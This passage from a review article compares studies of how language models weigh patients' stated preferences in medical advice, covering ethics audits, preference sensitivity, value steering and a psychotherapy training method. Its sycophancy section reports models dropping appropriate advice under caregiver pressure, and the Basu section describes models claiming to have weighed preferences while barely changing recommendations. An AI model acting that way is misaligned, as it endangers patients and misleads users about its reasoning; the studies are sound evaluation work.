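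A simpler audit compared models only with one another. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short dilemmas, each ending in a yes-or-no question about a proposed action, and tested five models on them three times. The share of yes answers was 39% to 44% for four of the models, with no statistically significant differences among them, and 17% for the fifth, Llama-3-8B, which is much smaller.

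On average, two models gave the same answer in 79% of comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 53% agreement, given how often the models said no. The choice of model would change the advice in roughly one comparison in five. Mitsuyama and colleagues didn't define correct answers or involve patients, so their audit can't show which model gave better advice.

### Changing only what the patient says

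Basu changed a patient's wishes to see whether the recommendation changed too, which neither of the other studies did. Basu tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

The two cases came from notes about patients on Medicaid. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added one of 13 statements to each case. Twelve were pairs of opposite preferences, one pair for each of six subjects: quality or length of life, risk, cost, natural or conventional treatment, the burden of treatment, and how much the patient wanted to decide for herself. The thirteenth was that the patient had stated no preferences. Testing four models on every combination of case and statement took 104 trials.

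Each model made a recommendation and rated how aggressive that recommendation was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu's sensitivity index is the average change in this rating when preferences were stated, compared with when they weren't, divided by 4, the largest possible change. For eight of the statements, Basu had also predicted whether the rating should rise or fall.

| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change in points | Sensitivity index | Changes in the expected direction |
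|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |

The first column matters most for patients who don't say what they want. GPT-5.2 would give them more aggressive recommendations than Claude or Gemini would, at least by the models' own ratings.

Whenever a patient stated a preference, the models marked it as acknowledged. This is weak evidence that they used it, because the instructions told them to take preferences into account and to fill in a true-or-false field for whether they had. Basu contrasts this perfect record with the small changes in the ratings and concludes that a model can appear to consider a preference while barely changing its recommendation.

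That warning is reasonable, but the index makes the changes look smaller than they were. Basu's text also describes them as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which conflicts with the index of 0.13 to 0.27. A model that starts at 3 can move only two points in either direction, so its index can't exceed 0.5. DeepSeek-R1 therefore moved more than half as far as it could. A model that starts at 2 can drop only one point when a patient asks for gentler care. The average also includes four statements, about treatment burden and who decides, that Basu didn't expect to affect aggressiveness.

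Two cases with one run each are too few to rank the models. The models also produced the ratings themselves, and no clinician checked them. A model could lower its rating from 4 to 3 and still recommend the same drug. Newer models have since replaced all four, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on the newer ones.

Basu also tested six variations of GPT-5.2's instructions on the heart case. Two helped slightly. Telling the model to score each treatment against several criteria raised the number of changes in the expected direction from four to five out of eight, as did telling it to state its default leanings first. Making the model list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced its sensitivity. None of the differences was statistically significant. Another variation used a second prompt to review the recommendation, but the model never received the comments, so this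 variation could not have helped.

### Teaching a model one person's priorities

Instructions can also include examples of the choices a person would make. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this with the 200 pairs of simulated patients on which he had compared three models' priorities with his own. He showed each model 100 of his other decisions and then repeated the test. His Alignment Compliance Index measures the effect:

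ACI = (C after − C before) + λ × (P after − P before)

C is the model's average agreement with the target decisions, in this case Kohane's. P is the average agreement between the model's repeated runs, and λ is the weight given to this consistency. Kohane set λ to 1 and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The examples raised GPT-4o's agreement with him from 0.17 to 0.26, but lowered Gemini Advanced's from 0.23 to 0.14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.17 to 0.05. GPT-4o's index was 0.42, mostly from greater consistency.

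The index can therefore rise when a model becomes more consistent, even if it doesn't become more faithful. When Kohane told GPT-4o to choose the patient who would gain more QALYs, its agreement with him fell from 0.17 to 0.09, but its index was 1.07, the highest in the study, because its runs became identical. A designer who wants a model to follow patients' priorities should look at C and P separately.

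In another of Kohane's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched him perfectly on 20 comparisons between patients with mild and serious conditions. When he changed his rule to put anyone with eye pain first, the model's agreement was only 0.31, and examples didn't improve it. The earlier perfect score probably reflected priorities the model already had, so it is important to test whether a model can follow a changed rule.

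Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, got better results by rewriting the prompts. Three older models matched the majority view of five physicians in 22 to 27 of 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy at first, and in 38 to 40 after the rewriting. But the researchers kept revising the prompts on the same 44 cases until the results stopped improving, so the gains might not carry over to new cases. Physicians set the standard in both studies, which leaves open whether a model could learn a patient's priorities this way.

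### Giving way to a harmful request

A model can also follow a preference too readily, agreeing with the user even when this makes its advice worse. Researchers call this sycophancy. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) studied it in conversations with simulated caregivers, who were adult children of older patients, parents of young ones, or pet owners. The 450 cases came from clinical guidelines and professional reference materials, and each had a recommended course of action and an inferior one.

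The same case could begin with the caregiver asking what to do without stating a preference (the neutral version), wanting the inferior action, or wanting the recommended one. A language model playing the caregiver then continued the conversation for up to five exchanges.

The table covers cases in which the model's first answer to the neutral question was appropriate. It shows the percentage of these cases in which the model then gave inappropriate advice within five exchanges.

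| Model | No stated preference | Caregiver wants inferior care | Caregiver wants recommended care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9 | 33.9 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2 | 32.7 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8 | 44.4 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3 | 70.2 | 20.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5 | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8 | 74.9 | 38.0 |

Kimi K2.5 gave inappropriate advice in 37.5% of cases when the caregiver wanted inferior care, but it also did so in 27.5% of cases in the neutral version, which had no such pressure, so sycophancy can't explain most of its failures. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures appeared only under pressure. A caregiver's insistence did little harm when the request was a good one (last column).

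A single-exchange test would miss much of the problem. When the caregiver wanted inferior care, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of its first answers, but the total reached 42.0% after one follow-up message. In one conversation about a baby who spat up milk, it offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing drug while explaining the objections to it.

The true effect may be smaller than the table suggests, because another language model, GPT-6 Luna, judged the answers. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 conversations about older people and children. In the matched cases, they found that a preference for inferior care raised the failure rate by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points, compared with 46.7 points in GPT-6 Luna's judgments.

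Telling the models to put appropriate care for the patient first helped somewhat. In the children's cases, when caregivers pressed their request in various ways, this instruction cut Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40.1% to 32.4%.

### Responsiveness or mere agreement

A model can score excellently on either Basu's test or Mishra and colleagues' test without being a good adviser. A model that does whatever the user asks would get a perfect score for direction in Basu's test, but would give in to every harmful request in Mishra and colleagues' test. A model that ignores the user's wishes entirely would resist every harmful request, but its answers would never change in Basu's test.

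A better test would give the same model two kinds of case. In the first, two treatments are medically reasonable, so the recommendation should change with the patient's priorities. In the second, the user asks for something harmful, and the recommendation should stay the same. Including a neutral version of each case would show how often the model changes its advice for no reason.

The test should also vary who makes the request. Mishra and colleagues did this with 112 cases about older people, in which either the patient or the patient's adult child asked for the same inferior care. The request raised the failure rate by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 points when it came from the child, a difference that could be due to chance.

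A caregiver's request for inferior care should not have the same authority as a patient's, because the right to refuse care belongs to the patient. But when a caregiver made such a request, the models' answers rarely included a question about the patient's own wishes or a suggestion to find out what they were. One or the other appeared in 12.6% of the first inappropriate answers, and in 17.5% of the final answers when the advice had stayed appropriate.

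Mishra and colleagues judged advice by its clinical merits, regardless of who asked for it. Some of the failures in conversations with patients may therefore have been cases where the model respected an informed refusal. To distinguish these cases from sycophancy, a test would have to check whether the patient understood what she was giving up and whether the model had told her.

### Steering models towards diverse values

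Some researchers have tried to make models reflect a wider range of values. Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, built a benchmark for such attempts from existing opinion surveys and collections of moral dilemmas. It has 13,601 short situations, such as refusing a vaccine, and 5,245 multiple-choice questions, and it defines success in three ways:

- Coverage: the answer mentions the different values at stake, such as health, autonomy and the duty to protect others.
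- Steering: the answer reflects a particular value or group that the user has specified.
- Distribution: the model's probabilities for the possible answers match how opinion is divided in a population.

Steering a model toward a patient's stated values comes closest to acting on what she says. Covering a range of values could help a patient who is still deciding, but a model can mention autonomy without acting on it. Matching a population's opinions does little for a patient who has already said what she wants.

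Shetty and colleagues tested eight models with several methods. In one, Modular Pluralism, a main model combines comments from smaller models trained on the views of different communities. Simply instructing the main model to include diverse views gave better coverage than Modular Pluralism in the standard version of all eight models. The highest coverage was 40.6%, from Gemma-7B with that instruction. These scores favour long answers because a program checks each sentence for a match with each value.

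*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty et al., 2025) replaced the community models with invented characters. Its system, EthosAgents, creates six characters for each question, with different values, ethical outlooks, emotions and roles, such as a public health official concerned with collective wellbeing. A language model comments on the question as each character. The main model then summarises the comments, picks the most relevant one or averages the characters' answers, depending on which kind of success is the goal.

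EthosAgents raised Qwen2.5-7B's coverage from 32.4% to 44.3%. But Zhong and colleagues left out the simple instruction to include diverse views, which had done best in the earlier study. EthosAgents' coverage is lower than the scores published in that study for four of the seven models they tested, including ChatGPT (21.1% versus 32.2%). Its advantage for Qwen2.5-14B is uncertain because Zhong and colleagues report its coverage as 42.7% in one place and 25.5% in another.

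EthosAgents scored between 58% and 67% on steering across the six models whose results Zhong and colleagues highlight. Items had 2.3 options on average, so guessing would score roughly 44%.

No patients judged any of these answers. Two of the paper's authors and GPT-4o compared EthosAgents with the other methods on 100 situations, and the two authors agreed with each other only moderately. Two annotators from outside the project and GPT-4 evaluated a later method, *VISPA* (2026), which removes the conflict of interest but still doesn't show what patients think.

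### A therapy model based on a patient survey

Patients had a larger part in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the past two years. Empathy was the top priority for 62.7% of them. The other qualities in the survey were active listening, trust, respect for autonomy and support for changes that patients choose themselves. All five had average ratings above 4 out of 5, so it is hard to tell from the ratings how patients would trade one quality against another.

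The survey then shaped the model's training as follows:

1. The researchers turned 150 of the participants into written profiles, 100 for training and 50 for testing.
2. A small language model, Mistral-7B, wrote five replies to each of 2,379 posts from people seeking help on Reddit.
3. GPT-5 played 50 of the training profiles for each post and ranked the replies on each of the five qualities and on safety.
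4. The researchers pooled the rankings, giving each reply 10, 5, 0, −5 or −10 points according to its place.
5. They trained a separate reward model for each of the six criteria on the best and worst replies, then used empathy rankings and the other criteria's reward models to train the therapy model.

The points fall by the same amount at each step, so this is a Borda count, though the designers chose it openly. Despite the word "personalized" in the title, the result is one model for everybody, so a participant who cared most about autonomy gets the same replies as one who cared most about empathy.

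GPT-5 played the 50 test profiles and compared each version's replies to 600 new posts with other models' replies. A version trained only for empathy won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy and 47.8% on safety. Giving empathy and safety equal weight changed these figures to 77.6% and 62.6%. The version trained on all six criteria won 74.1% of comparisons on overall preference, but its safety score of 52.3% was not significantly better than the untrained model's 46.8%. Adding more goals seems to have reduced the gain in safety, which the researchers describe as non-negotiable.

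In a blind comparison on 100 posts, six licensed clinicians generally preferred the six-criteria model to the untrained one. So did crowd workers in a separate test. But the majority of simulated patient profiles favoured the six-criteria model on essentially every post, while the majority of clinicians favoured it on about 70% of the posts where they weren't tied. The clinicians agreed with one another on overall preference barely more than chance would predict.

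Real patients supplied the priorities, but GPT-5 guessed how they would judge the replies. Beikzadeh and colleagues used profiles because having many people with mental illness rate thousands of replies raises practical and ethical problems. That is a good reason not to ask patients for every rating, but having some of the participants rate a few dozen replies would have shown how often GPT-5 guessed correctly.
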